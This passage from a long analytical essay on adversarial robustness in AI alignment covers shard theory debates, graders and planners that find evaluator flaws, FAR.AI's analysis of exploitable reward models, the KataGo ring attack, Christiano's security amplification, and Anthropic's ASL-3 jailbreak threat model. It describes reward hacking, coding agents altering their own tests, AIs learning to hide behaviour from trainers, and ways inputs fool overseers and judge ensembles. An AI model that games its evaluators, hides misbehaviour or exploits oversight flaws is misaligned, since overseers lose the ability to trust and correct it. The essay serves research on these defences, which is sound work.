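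Turner replied that values don't have to be perfect, as the candy example shows. Shah agreed, but said he was worried about mistaken rewards rather than missing rules. A trainer might mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones, reward the plan that produced them, and so create a shard that favours pictures. This shard would then direct the AI's full search power toward pictures. Shah also said that a grader doesn't have to be perfect, only good enough that the actor in question can't exploit its mistakes.

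Shah seems right on both points. An attack the actor can't find doesn't belong in the threat model, so a grader with flaws the actor can't find can be safe under the system reading. Turner's best reply is that the actor will become able to find those flaws as it improves, whereas a child who values hard work will have no more reason to look for loopholes as an adult. That is a real advantage, but it doesn't help if training produced the wrong value.

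The two also disagreed about what counts as the dangerous design. Turner had sketched a program for his preferred agent. It starts with a plan to do nothing, draws five possible modifications, and adopts the first that its diamond shard rates as an improvement. Shah thought this looked exactly like an actor working for a grader. Turner answered that the difference lies in where the modifications come from. A planner rewarded in training for making diamonds will suggest ways to make diamonds, while one rewarded for high grades will suggest studying the grader. He admitted he hadn't found a definition that cleanly separates the two designs.

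If Turner is right about where the difference lies, safety depends on how training shaped the planner, which a diagram of the finished program doesn't show. Considering only a few plans doesn't ensure safety either, because a competent planner doesn't pick them at random. If it did, five plans would almost never include a one-in-a-million trick.

A commenter on Turner's essay raises another objection, about what happens as an AI matures. The commenter imagines the hard-working child on a tropical island during a pandemic, where he has to study by himself while his grandmother cooks him cakes. The situations that used to make him work are gone. He can still succeed if he has noticed that he values hard work and makes it a deliberate goal, for example by watching for new distractions and planning around them. But once he can state the goal, he can also try to maximize it. The commenter expects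 a capable AI to work out what its shards have in common and combine them into a single goal to pursue. The result might look nothing like what its trainers intended, as when a kind person reasons his way into an extreme ideology.

Someone replied that the child's existing shards must have produced the decision to make hard work a goal, so they are still in control. The same person doubted that many children who oppose killing and like cheering people up abandon those values when they grow up and become interested in philosophy. The first commenter pointed to people who deliberately act on abstract conclusions and expected superintelligences to do the same. Human behaviour supports the reply, since few people give up their ordinary decency for a theory, but it is weak evidence about an AI that might follow an argument much further than people do.

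### Diamonds and Liemonds

A forum question from February 2023, *Do the Safety Properties of Powerful AI Systems Need to be Adversarially Robust?*, led to the most detailed version of this argument. The questioner understood why ChatGPT needed adversarial robustness, because some of its 100 million users were deliberately trying to break its rules, but asked where the pressure would come from in an AI that nobody was attacking. An AI that is trying to break its own safety properties is already unsafe, so assuming that it is trying seems to assume that its designers have failed.

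One answerer replied that the pressure comes from the AI's planning module. An AI might have three neural networks. The first predicts what each action will lead to, the second suggests promising actions, and the third, the value network, rates the outcomes. The AI uses the first two to explore many possible futures and takes the action that leads to the highest rating. If the value network mistakenly rates some bad outcomes highly, this procedure will tend to find them.

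The answerer made an exception for language models, which at the time mostly predicted text and had no planning module. The exception no longer covers the leading systems, because companies now train language models with reinforcement learning to carry out long tasks as agents.

An objector answered that planning is a tool the whole agent uses. Someone who wants to go to a bar plans a route to the bar, and doesn't search for whatever thought would feel most satisfying. An agent that wants diamonds will likewise use its planner to find ways to get diamonds, not ways to get a high rating from its own value network.

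The answerer then invented "Liemonds", fakes that are much cheaper to make than diamonds but that the AI's value function counts as diamonds. Suppose the AI has three things it could think about:

- It could simulate other superintelligences, which might hack it.
- It could study how to make diamonds.
- It could study how to make Liemonds.

An AI that knows it can be fooled avoids the first problem, as Turner predicts. It then notices that Liemonds are easier to make than diamonds and fills the universe with them. By its own values Liemonds are as good as diamonds, so it hasn't fooled itself.

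The objector doubted that the AI would ever think of Liemonds. In training it received rewards for diamonds and learned habits of thought that lead to diamonds. People make Liemonds by a different process, so the AI would have to ask different questions to learn about them, which nothing in its history prompts it to do. If it reads about diamonds or visits a jeweller, it will mostly learn about real ones, which should make its concept more accurate.

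To show how such a thought might arise anyway, the answerer described a person who values saving lives. This person might conclude that freezing people's heads, so that someone can later upload their minds to a computer, would save a great many lives. Intelligent people do think of this, even though nothing in their past involved uploaded minds and it is a bizarre loophole from the standpoint of evolution, because uploaded people have no genes.

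The example is good because the person is looking for ways to save lives, not for a flaw in his own values. His concept of a life covers more than the process that produced it would have favoured. An AI could find Liemonds in the same way. But this is a failure to instil the right concept, as in Shah's example of the pictures, and it doesn't require the AI to search for its own errors. Making the AI reflective won't prevent it, because the AI has no reason to think it has made a mistake.

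### Which designs need a robust evaluator?

The two made more progress in the 2023 discussion when they turned to specific designs. One has a detailed model of the world and a function *U* that gives a utility to each possible history *h*, including the AI's own action. It picks a history at random with probability

P(*h*) = exp(*U*(*h*)/*T*) / Σ exp(*U*(*h*′)/*T*)

and takes the action in that history. The sum runs over all histories, and *T* is a small number that controls how strongly the AI favours high utilities.

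Suppose that *T* = 1 and that *U* assigns a utility of 10 to every honest history and 30 to the one history in a million that contains a trick. Each trick history is then e²⁰, or about 485 million, times as likely as any single honest one. Honest histories outnumber tricks by about a million to one, but the AI still picks a trick about 99.8% of the time.

Both agreed that *U* has to be adversarially robust in this design, but the objector thought the design was foolish because no practical AI could consider every history. The answerer replied that the AI needn't consider them one by one. If the world model has a simple enough structure, a standard algorithm gives the same result efficiently, and leaving out only the dangerous histories would make that algorithm more complicated.

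They disagreed about actor-critic training, in which one network (the critic) learns to predict how well things will turn out, and its predictions train another (the actor) to choose actions. If the critic overvalued blue diamonds, the answerer expected the actor to absorb this preference, so that it might paint its diamonds blue if it later found blue paint. The objector said that the critic shapes the actor, but the actor doesn't use it to choose actions. On this view, an actor that never painted a diamond in training was never rewarded for it, so it has no particular inclination to start.

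Developers have since seen many trained models exploit their evaluators. Coding agents, for example, sometimes alter the tests that measure their work, or write code that passes those tests without solving the problem. This shows that reinforcement learning can produce an AI that games its score, but it doesn't settle the argument about the paint, because both sides predict that an AI will use a trick that earned rewards in training. They disagree about tricks that become possible only after training. The useful evidence there would be an AI that exploited a flaw in its evaluator unlike any it had exploited before.

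The discussion also proposes a compromise, limiting how hard the AI selects. One network generates plausible histories, and the AI picks the best of 10,000, which is about 13 bits of selection (log₂ 10,000). If it takes 20 bits to find a plan that fools the evaluator, or about one plan in a million, a single search is fairly safe, with a risk of 1% in the diamond example. But an AI that makes 100 such searches considers a million plans, and the chance that at least one of them fools the evaluator is 63%. The limit therefore has to apply to the total selection across all the AI's searches, and nobody knows how many bits a real evaluator can withstand.

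### The example of human values

Another answerer argued that people prove values can work without being robust. There are surely arguments and experiences that would lead almost anyone to act against their own better judgement, yet most people get by because they don't go looking for them. If a genie offered you a 30,000-word book optimized to convince you that it contained the solution to AI alignment, you would be wise to doubt that it did. The answerer thought ChatGPT was similar. People could make it misbehave, but it didn't steer conversations towards prompts that would do so, and users who weren't trying to break it were therefore mostly unaffected.

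Someone else replied with a story about a role-playing game. The game master has planned epic battles, but the players find that under his home-made rules a mixture of bread, garlic and a healing potion causes an enormous explosion. They use it to blow up every enemy, including the final boss. The players have nothing against the game master and are just good at using his rules.

The right comparison depends on whether the AI treats its values as a person treats his own or as a player treats someone else's rules. The players don't share the game master's wish for epic battles, so they have no reason to avoid using the explosion. A player who did want an epic battle would leave the garlic alone. This supports Turner's distinction, but it means training has to produce an AI that shares the wish, even though the trainers can only reward it for following the rules.

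Human values have also faced an easier test than an advanced AI's values would. People have roughly the same abilities as those who try to manipulate them, yet con artists still fool enough people to make a living. Most people also can't rewrite their own minds or choose from a million plans.

Another answer in the forum thread used a point attributed there to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that a process that optimizes some variables tends to push the ones its designers forgot to extreme values. The response was that training an AI hard towards a target doesn't produce an AI that pursues the target. GPT-3, an early language model, was trained intensively to predict text accurately, but if asked to choose its own training material, it doesn't pick the text that is easiest to predict. The response is correct about GPT-3, but Russell's point still applies to a system that does optimize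 when it makes decisions, as the design with *U* does.

### Is there an adversary in training?

Quintin Pope, who developed shard theory with Turner, objected more broadly to the security analogy in March 2023, in a long response to a podcast interview with Yudkowsky. He argued that intuitions from computer security transfer poorly to machine learning. Security experts face intelligent opponents, he said, but training has no opponent unless a misaligned AI already exists, so it would be circular to assume one in order to show that training will produce a misaligned AI.

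This is a good objection to treating every training error as a hostile act. But optimization pressure can come from sources other than an opponent. If graders mistake confident answers for correct ones, training will favour confidence even if no one intended it. Yudkowsky's argument requires only some process that reliably finds such flaws, and training can be one. Pope's point still matters because this pressure is limited. Training amplifies the flaws that occur in its examples, whereas an opponent can work out which flaws the examples missed.

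A related argument is that neural networks tolerate damage that would ruin ordinary software. Engineers can often delete a layer from a large network, or average the weights of two networks trained from the same starting point, and still have a working network. If they deleted a random part of an operating system's kernel, the computer would probably not start. On this view, the security mindset comes from a field whose systems are unusually fragile.

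The tolerance is real, but it applies to random damage. Researchers have known for over a decade that a carefully chosen change to an image, too slight for a person to notice, can make a network misclassify it, even though the same network may cope with far larger random changes. In Schneier's terms, these networks do well on Murphy's computer and badly on Satan's. Their tolerance is a good reason to expect an AI's values to survive small accidents in training, which is what Turner's candy example needs, but not to expect them to survive inputs that someone has chosen to break them.

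One could also object that Pope reduces the security mindset to what Coral called ordinary paranoia, since designers can make mistaken assumptions whether or not they have an opponent. But if the mindset means only that designers should look for their own mistakes, Pope has little reason to reject it, and it no longer supports the demand that values withstand every possible input. That demand has to be based on an estimate of how hard something will search for the mistakes.

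### False assumptions and capable learners

A later version of the argument doesn't need a planner, a grader or an opponent. It starts from the observation that an assumption is either true or false, so it can't be broken by force. If all the designers' assumptions are true, including that they are enough for safety, the system is safe. The danger comes only from false assumptions. Because a learning system's basic job is to find out what is true, a more capable AI is more likely to learn the fact that the designers got wrong, whether or not it is an agent.

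For example, designers might remove dangerous information from an AI's training data and assume the AI can't learn it. But a capable enough AI might infer the information from what is missing. The designers would then be safer with a less capable AI, and in that sense their situation is adversarial.

This explains why greater ability can undermine a safety measure even if nobody designed the AI to look for plans. But the argument needs another premise, because learning that an assumption is false doesn't cause harm by itself. An AI might learn that a bank's passwords are weak and do nothing with the fact. For harm to follow, the AI or someone it informs has to act on what it knows. If the argument doesn't assume an agent inside the AI, it has to assume one outside, such as a user with bad intentions or an automatic process that turns the AI's output into action.

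The argument also doesn't show that every safeguard must hold. The safety argument for the earlier system of A, B and C uses two assumptions, "A holds" and "B or C holds". If the AI discovers a flaw in B, the second assumption is still true as long as C holds. So only the assumptions that the safety argument uses have to be true, which is all the system reading requires. Designers who wrote "B and C both hold" in their safety argument assumed more than they needed.

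Applied to Turner's proposal, this test requires at least three assumptions to be true, though it doesn't require each shard to give the right answer in every situation. Training has to give the AI a concept of diamonds close enough to the designers' own, the AI has to recognize the kinds of thinking that would deceive it, and both have to remain true as it becomes more capable. The proposal depends on each assumption unless the designers add something that would catch its failure. A grader that can't withstand its actor is a good reason to choose another design, but Turner's design has assumptions that are also hard to check.

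The threat model matters too, because an AI's own search is only one source of pressure. To defend imperfect values, Turner imagines a shard that controls all of an AI's decisions whenever the AI sees a certain QR code and is otherwise inactive. He expects the long-run results to be much the same as without the shard. That is plausible if the AI can encounter the code only by accident, and an AI that knew about the shard could avoid looking at the code. It is much less plausible if the AI deals with the public and someone who has learned about the code can show it to the AI deliberately.

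## Reward models and overseers: a reliable whole from parts that can be fooled

Turner and his critics argued about graders inside a finished AI, but companies also use graders to train AI. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare an AI's outputs, and a second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements. The reward model scores far more output than people could read, and a training algorithm adjusts the AI to get higher scores. If the reward model overrates some kind of output, training pushes the AI towards producing it.

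In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), researchers at the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI said their best guess was that a moderately well-resourced attacker could exploit every machine learning system of the time that solved a non-trivial task. They call the AI that acts in the world the main system, and any AI that helps train or check it a helper. Most alignment proposals rely on helpers, so if that guess is right, most rely on parts that can be fooled.

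### When the main system would exploit its helper

FAR.AI rated five approaches by whether the main system could find a flaw in its helper and whether anything would push it to do so. The ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements.

| Approach | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit the helper | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
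| Scalable oversight | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Iterated distillation and amplification by imitation | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The main system's ability to fool the helper depends on how much computing power is available to search for ways to do it, and on how much information the system has about the helper. It might have only a rough idea of what tests to expect, or it might have the helper's full code. Training can also give the system an incentive to fool the helper, even if the system has no intention of doing so.

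The incentive to fool a reward model is high because fooling it is one way of doing what the training rewards. The incentive is also high in scalable oversight, where AI assistants help people judge work they couldn't judge alone, for instance by debating each other. The resulting judgement is still the training signal. The assistants may stop the main system from fooling the person, but they don't help against an output that fools both the person and the assistants.

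In imitation learning, the main system learns to match recorded examples of human behaviour. It has no score to inflate, and the nearest equivalent to cheating is memorizing the examples, which is fairly harmless. But its performance stops at about the human level.

Paul Christiano proposed iterated distillation and amplification to get past that level. Developers start with a model that imitates a person and let it consult copies of itself about parts of a hard question. They then train a new model to give the combined answer directly, and repeat the process. The helper is the original model. Its copies may be good at identifying their own weak points, so the ability to exploit them is high. But asking the copies questions that make them fail would get in the way of answering the original question, so the incentive is low. The danger is that one corrupted answer could corrupt the rest.

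Auditing tools examine a main system without training it, so the system can't practise against them and may not know which tests to expect. It would still have a reason to fool the auditor if it had long-term goals and realized it would be tested. Developers can also create pressure to fool the audit by adjusting the training of a model that fails and trying again. FAR.AI expects companies to do this when the model is expensive. After enough attempts, a bad model may pass by luck.

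### Why weak helpers matter most

FAR.AI worries most about helper systems, such as reward models and overseers, because a flaw in one can give the main system the wrong aims. A main system with the right aims might be tolerable even if outsiders can sometimes trick it, particularly if it can find and repair its own weaknesses.

A part that can be fooled is more or less tolerable depending on who can reach it and what it can do when tricked. An email agent whose only goal is to serve its user can still be tricked into sending the user's files to a stranger. The researchers acknowledge this danger for more capable systems, which they expect governments and perhaps misaligned AIs to attack.

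They also don't ask for an AI that never errs. They count adversarial robustness as solved if nobody can practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. It would still count as solved if an attacker could permanently trick an AI into conceding 10% more in a trade. Their example is a self-driving car whose reward model gives 1 point for arriving, takes off 10 for crashing, and mistakenly gives 3 for circling the block whenever certain stickers appear on the road signs. An attacker could use the stickers to delay the passengers, but the error doesn't reward a crash. This applies the system reading to a single network, which may give wrong answers as long as none of them leads to a catastrophe.

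Even by that standard, the researchers gave only a 20% chance that anyone would solve robustness before AI transforms the economy, a 45% chance that someone would solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that no one ever would.

### The attack on KataGo

Their main evidence came from the board game Go. Image classifiers and language models were known to be easy to fool, but a system that was good enough at its task might not be. KataGo, an open-source Go program, already played far better than any human, and a program trained to win should be hard to exploit.

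In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. Training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 97% of its games against a superhuman version. In the most successful attack, KataGo forms a ring of stones around a small enemy group and fails to detect that the ring is about to be captured. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned this attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

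Searching further ahead before each move helped KataGo only partly. An earlier attack won 99% of games when KataGo didn't search at all, but failed once KataGo examined 32 positions per move. The ring attack still won 76% of games when KataGo examined 10 million. Search can correct a network's shallow mistakes, but here the network misjudged the positions that the search relied on.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences.

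| Defence | Result against the earlier attack | Result against newly trained attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra practice on positions from the attack | The original attacker never won | A retrained version won 92% of games |
| Nine alternating rounds of training an attacker and a defender | Earlier attackers won a low single-digit percentage | One attacker won 90% of games; another, trained with under 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% |
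| A different type of neural network, the vision transformer | The ring attack still worked | The ring attack still worked |

The second defence did make attacks harder. *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, reports that the attacker with the 81% win rate won only 4% of games when the defender examined 4,096 positions per move instead of 512. But the other attacker still won 42% of games when the defender examined 65,536. The new attacks were mostly variants of the ring, and the differences between them barely matter to a human player.

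KataGo has become stronger since then. Its training site announced new networks in March and April 2026, but the site's ratings come from games between KataGo networks, so they measure ordinary strength and not resistance to attack. In July 2026 the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, won a three-game match against KataGo. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* (2026) reported that he was the first person to defeat it, but the expert who used the ring attack had done so years earlier. According to the Chinese newspaper *Yangcheng Evening News* (2026), Shin started each game with a two-stone advantage, worth about 17 points, and had five hours to think, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move. He won the second game by protecting that lead. His victory is therefore evidence of how strong KataGo is under a handicap, but it is little evidence of whether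 KataGo has become easier or harder to exploit.

The attacks on the Go program KataGo were a good test of the claim that great ability brings robustness, and the claim failed. They were a less direct test of reward models and overseers, because the attackers could query a frozen copy of KataGo as often as they liked. Training an AI against a fixed reward model is similar, but auditing it once at the end of training is not, and neither is training it against a reward model that people keep correcting.

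### Does a reward model have to withstand every output?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised that last case in a comment on FAR.AI's analysis. He argued that ordinary RLHF doesn't need an adversarially robust reward model if human feedback keeps arriving. When the AI finds outputs that the reward model overrates, people give samples of them lower ratings, and the reward model learns from those ratings. The reward model has to be accurate only about what the current AI produces, and only until the next batch of feedback. A weak reward model therefore requires more human feedback, but Greenblatt thought the amount required was falling as models grew.

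In his view, the threat model for a reward model contains only the outputs the current AI is likely to try. This is a legitimate use of the system reading, because developers release the trained AI and discard the reward model, so the reward model's remaining flaws don't matter.

The FAR.AI researcher who answered him partly agreed but thought the amount of feedback could matter enormously. As an invented example, suppose each of the reward model's mistakes depends on a combination of 30 yes-or-no features. The model might need only 30 corrections if it can learn from them which features mislead it, but it needs about a billion (2³⁰) if it has to see each combination separately. In that case, people might as well score the AI's outputs directly. The researcher saw no reason to expect the corrections in RLHF to generalize better than deliberate adversarial training, which had left models vulnerable.

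The later Go experiments can be read as support for either of them. In the nine alternating rounds, each defender usually learned to beat the attacker from the round before, which is the local correction Greenblatt relies on, but the next attacker usually found a new way to win. In RLHF, this pattern would be acceptable if people caught each new exploit and training then removed it from the AI, but it would be a failure if the last exploit went unnoticed.

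Greenblatt also doubted that exploiting a reward model is dangerous. He expected an AI that learned to write useless text that scores well to be a worse product. The problem would show up early, in models too weak to do much harm, and companies would have a commercial reason to fix it. He was more concerned about outputs that fool the people giving the feedback.

The FAR.AI researcher gave two reasons to worry anyway. First, RLHF has worked well partly because it brings out abilities that a model already has. Training a model to do something far better than any person would take many more steps. Companies couldn't afford fresh human judgements for all of them, so they would have to rely on the reward model for longer. Second, rewarding bad behaviour even briefly might strengthen some part of the AI that works against its trainers. When the trainers discover the behaviour and start punishing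 it, training might remove that part or might teach it to hide better.

The second reason is more serious because it would make a temporary error permanent, but it was a conjecture. Greenblatt's reply covers errors that stay visible, but not an AI that learns from being corrected which errors people notice.

Nobody disputes that exploitation happens. FAR.AI mentions reward models that gave high scores to gibberish, and an AI that learned in training to look as if it had grasped an object when it hadn't. The false grasp fooled people, so more human feedback would have made the problem worse. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) argues that the same optimization that produces exploits also produced AlphaGo's "Move 37", which went against centuries of human practice in Go. If so, developers can't easily suppress exploits without also losing discoveries like that move. The coding agents that alter their own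 tests show that the problem has persisted in much more capable systems. They don't refute Greenblatt, though, because people don't correct an automatic test while the AI trains against it.

The dispute also depends on whether people can tell good outputs from bad ones. Daniel Ziegler, who has worked on training language models for high reliability, explained on the AXRP podcast (*Training for Very High Reliability*, 2022) that developers want powerful AI to do things that people can't do themselves and probably don't understand. For such tasks, the steady supply of corrections that Greenblatt relies on may itself contain mistakes.

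### Limiting the pressure on a weak part

FAR.AI's researchers preferred fault-tolerant alignment, meaning methods that work even though helpers such as reward models have flaws. They favored this over having everyone work on making the helpers robust, because many researchers had spent a decade on robustness with modest results.

One such method is already common in RLHF. The training algorithm subtracts a penalty when the AI's outputs become too unlike those of the model it started from. Let π₀(*y*) be the probability that the original model produces output *y*, *r*(*y*) the reward model's score, and β the strength of the penalty. If training fully optimizes the combined objective, the AI produces *y* with a probability proportional to

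π₀(*y*) · exp(*r*(*y*)/β)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reward model gives ordinary answers a score of 1 and some gibberish a score of 10, and that the original model has a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing that gibberish. With β = 1, the trained AI produces the gibberish about eight times in a billion outputs. With the same flawed reward model and β = 0.2, it produces an ordinary answer only about once in 35 million outputs, and the gibberish the rest of the time.

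A strong enough penalty therefore makes the system reliable without fixing the reward model, by limiting how hard training can optimize for the reward model's score. But it also keeps the AI close to the original model. If that model already has bad aims, the penalty helps to preserve them. And if developers want abilities that the original model lacks, they have to weaken the penalty, and the gibberish may come back.

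The FAR.AI researcher proposed another method in the exchange with Greenblatt. Developers would train the AI against the current reward model, have people examine the results, and correct the reward model. They would then return the AI to its state before that round and repeat the round with the corrected reward model. They would move on only once people approved of the result.

Ordinary RLHF corrects an AI that has already been rewarded for the exploit. This procedure discards that AI, so the one developers keep never learns from a reward that people would have rejected. The reward model doesn't have to resist a new exploit the first time, but it does have to resist the same exploit afterward. Repeating the training slows the process, and the researcher suggested measuring the slowdown to find out how much of a handicap weak robustness is. The method relies on people recognizing the exploit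 when they see it.

### Wei Dai and Christiano on adversarial inputs

Christiano had discussed the underlying question with the cryptographer Wei Dai in 2016. Christiano thought that controlling AI and securing it were basically the same problem, and that most control problems would first appear as security problems. Dai agreed that a security mindset was useful but hoped that alignment wouldn't literally require robustness to adversarial inputs.

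Christiano replied that it depended on the adversary. A powerful enough opponent can always defeat a computer system by breaking into the building, and something similar is probably true of an opponent much cleverer than the system. He would be satisfied with an AI that withstood any adversary no smarter than the best AI anyone could build with the available computing power. Ordinary security holes are so troubling because people can exploit them without being much smarter than the defender.

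Dai didn't see how this limit made the task easier. He knew of two ways to secure a system. One is to prove it secure, but nobody knows how to state "no smarter than the best available AI" precisely enough for a proof. The other is to find the holes before the attacker does, but a slightly smarter attacker will find some that the defenders missed.

Christiano thought the only viable option was adversarial training, in which a red team looks for inputs that cause a catastrophe and the AI learns to handle them. Dai objected that any red team has particular abilities and will find particular kinds of flaw, while another AI of similar power might find different ones. Someone also has to tell the red team which outcomes are catastrophes, and that person won't recognize all of them.

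The Go results later gave some support to Dai, since the nine rounds of training had not included the attacker with the 81% win rate.

Christiano's answer was a weaker standard, which requires the AI to behave well, with high probability, on inputs from any source that is easy enough to construct. Bad inputs may still exist, as long as finding one is too hard for anyone in the threat model. A password hash meets the same standard. Some string other than the password will generally produce the same hash, but a thief has no practical way of finding it.

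One commenter described an AI that fails only when its input contains a secret password. Outsiders have almost no chance of guessing the password, so testing would almost certainly miss the flaw, but the AI might know it. Because an input that is hard for one attacker to find can be easy for another, Christiano's target is only as good as the threat model's assumptions about who is searching and what they know.

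### Three judges and a vote

Christiano divided the work into two problems. *Reliability amplification* deals with an AI that occasionally fails by chance, on any input. *Security amplification* deals with particular inputs that make it fail almost every time.

He needed the first because his proposal for building capable systems combines many smaller decisions. If each of ten decisions has an independent 1% chance of going badly wrong, and any one failure can spoil the result, the combination fails 9.6% of the time.

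The familiar remedy is a majority vote. Suppose that three judges each make the wrong decision with probability *p*, independently of each other. The majority is wrong if exactly two are wrong or if all three are:

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

For *p* = 10%, this is 2.7% + 0.1% = 2.8%. If three such groups then vote, with each group counted as a single judge, putting 2.8% into the same formula gives an error rate of 0.23% for the nine judges. A third round, with 27 judges who each still err 10% of the time, brings the error rate down to about 1 in 63,000.

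Christiano's version is more complicated because open-ended tasks have many good answers. Three agents discuss the task and each proposes an action. Each agent then approves every proposal it considers good, and the group picks at random among those with the most approvals. This works only if good agents can recognize good proposals that differ from their own. If there were 99 good answers and one bad one, and the agents could never agree on which were good, voting couldn't reduce the error rate below 1%. Christiano also assumes that the agents have similar abilities. If the one faulty agent is far cleverer than the other two, it may talk them into a mistake they can't detect.

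The calculation fails completely if an attacker chooses the input, because copies of a judge share its weaknesses, as Schneider's replicas do. If a judge always errs on one input in ten and never on the rest, a majority vote of three copies will be wrong on the same tenth, and an attacker who finds one of those inputs will succeed every time. Christiano illustrated this with copies of himself. If a clever argument would persuade him to sabotage a project, it would also persuade ten copies of him.

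Voting can even make matters worse. The table shows what happens on one particular input, if the judges' remaining errors on it are independent.

| Chance that the input fools one judge | Three judges | Nine judges, in two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.23% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 71.6% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The vote strengthens whichever answer the judges already tend to give. An attacker therefore needs only an input that fools the judges slightly more than half the time, since further rounds of voting will make it work almost every time.

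Using different judges instead of copies would help, just as it helps to build a cipher from generators that work on different principles. The minimal cut sets are then the three pairs of judges, so the attacker must find a single input that fools two of them at once. How much harder this is depends on how similar the judges' weaknesses are. Superhuman Go programs that had learned separately turned out to have much the same weakness. Without any adjustment, the attacker trained on KataGo won about 3% of games against two others, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, which is low but better than human professionals do. The expert player needed only a few practice games to adapt the attack so that it often beat Leela Zero.

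### Splitting the question

Security amplification is an attempt to build a group that is harder to attack than any of its members. Christiano's method, *meta-execution*, keeps each member from seeing the whole input. One member decides how to divide a question into parts, and others handle the parts. They refer to anything they haven't seen by a label, as in "does [x] follow from [a] and [b]?"

He imagined, for example, an agent that fails whenever it sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". If an attacker puts the phrase in a message, no member of the group has to read the whole phrase. Different members can look at the individual words, and another can work with the information that a certain person is not doing a certain activity. The attacker now has to create a situation in which the group itself is likely to put the phrase together and show it to one member. The members don't know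 which phrase is dangerous, but they can vary their wording at random, which makes any particular unusual phrase hard to force.

Persuasive but false arguments are harder to handle, because somebody has to judge whether the argument is sound. The group can check each step separately and then check whether steps of that form justify the conclusion. Christiano admitted that an argument might pass these checks at every level and still be wrong. He wasn't sure whether to call that an attack, since an argument that remains convincing under such scrutiny may be convincing for good reasons.

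*Universality and security amplification* tries to make the idea measurable. It defines the complexity of a question *Q* as −log µ(*Q*), where µ(*Q*) is the probability that a fixed random process produces *Q*, so less likely questions are more complex. Suppose the simplest attack on one person is more complex than the simplest questions the method can't divide further. If every more complex question can be split repeatedly into simpler ones until all the pieces are simpler than that attack, no individual receives an attack. An attack on the group must therefore be more complex than an attack on an individual. Building a larger group out of such groups would raise the difficulty again.

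The argument works only if the parts are simpler than the original question, which isn't guaranteed. Half the time, Christiano's random process generates a question by first generating a larger one and then picking one of its parts. If the larger question has 16 parts, it yields any given part with a chance of 1 in 32. The part is then sure to be more probable than the original question only if all the questions that could have led to it are together at least 32 times as probable as the original. In other words, each part has to leave out about five bits of information about the original. "When did [a] happen?" easily meets this condition, since it could come from a question about the Great Depression, the Spanish flu or almost anything else.

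It also needs simple questions to be safe, and Christiano thought people could test whether they are. One person reading a random question every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week would read about 200,000 in a year, and ten people would read 2 million. He guessed that people who actively looked for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often, so a year of searching by ten people would be equivalent to testing between 20 million and 2 billion random questions. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random questions contain no attack on a careful person, but quite unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰.

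Like CaMeL, the method gives up some ability in exchange for security. Dai pointed out that a person who can translate a French sentence may be unable to explain how, so a group whose members each see only a fragment will translate badly. After enough rounds, nobody in the group would know French, and they could at best suggest a dictionary. Christiano accepted this and hoped that such a limited group could still work out how to learn from dictionaries and experts, but he didn't know whether it could.

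A group can also behave unsafely even if every member behaves safely. For example, one member might be asked what the user wants, and another which action best satisfies those wants. Each question is harmless, but together they can produce a system that single-mindedly pursues a possibly mistaken account of the user's wishes. Systems that ran CaMeL separately in each agent had a similar weakness. Another objection came from readers who know how attackers reuse fragments of a program's own code to make it do something new. They argued that a group that can answer any question can probably carry out any computation, including one that an attacker has hidden in the question.

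The idea has not become a working method. Christiano said from the start that security amplification would remove only the weaknesses inherited from people, not those that training introduces. The ring attack on KataGo exploits a weakness introduced by training. He later added a note to his original essay saying that meta-execution by itself clearly can't work, although he still found the general approach plausible. He also wrote that his measure of complexity couldn't be the right one. Some years later, a reader searched an alignment forum for the two terms, found only one passing mention in the previous three years, and asked whether researchers had solved the problem, dropped it or run out of ideas.

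## Filters against weapons misuse: a standard set for the whole system

Christiano wanted an AI that could withstand any attacker no smarter than the best AI of its day. Companies that sell AI have had to settle for a weaker aim against a narrower range of attackers. In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections for models that could help someone obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 was that dangerous, though it hadn't established that it was. Part of ASL-3 protects the model against theft, and the rest protects against misuse by ordinary users. For the protections against misuse, Anthropic published its threat model and an estimate of how often the defence would fail.

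### The assumed attacker

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) assumes the attacker is a person or group with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. Making such a weapon takes a lot of skill and often fails, so the company expects a non-expert to need sustained help. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates this help at dozens of questions over weeks or months. The harm is whatever the AI adds to the tools an attacker would have had in 2023. The filters are not meant to block a single well-known fact, such as the chemical formula of a nerve agent, although they often do.

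A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it answers questions its developer meant it to refuse. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a field and still get detailed, accurate answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains why by modelling a project with many steps. In a simplified version, an attacker needs detailed answers at all ten steps and has a 60% chance of getting one at each. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. With a universal jailbreak the steps are no longer independent, because whatever worked on the first question will probably work on the rest.

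Anthropic's policy at the time required safeguards that were "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Developers had to build several layers, each meant to catch what earlier ones missed. They had to show that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get dangerous information *consistently*. They also had to repair breaches before "the overall system" gave an attacker much help. Because the policy planned for breaches, it can't have required every safeguard to hold.

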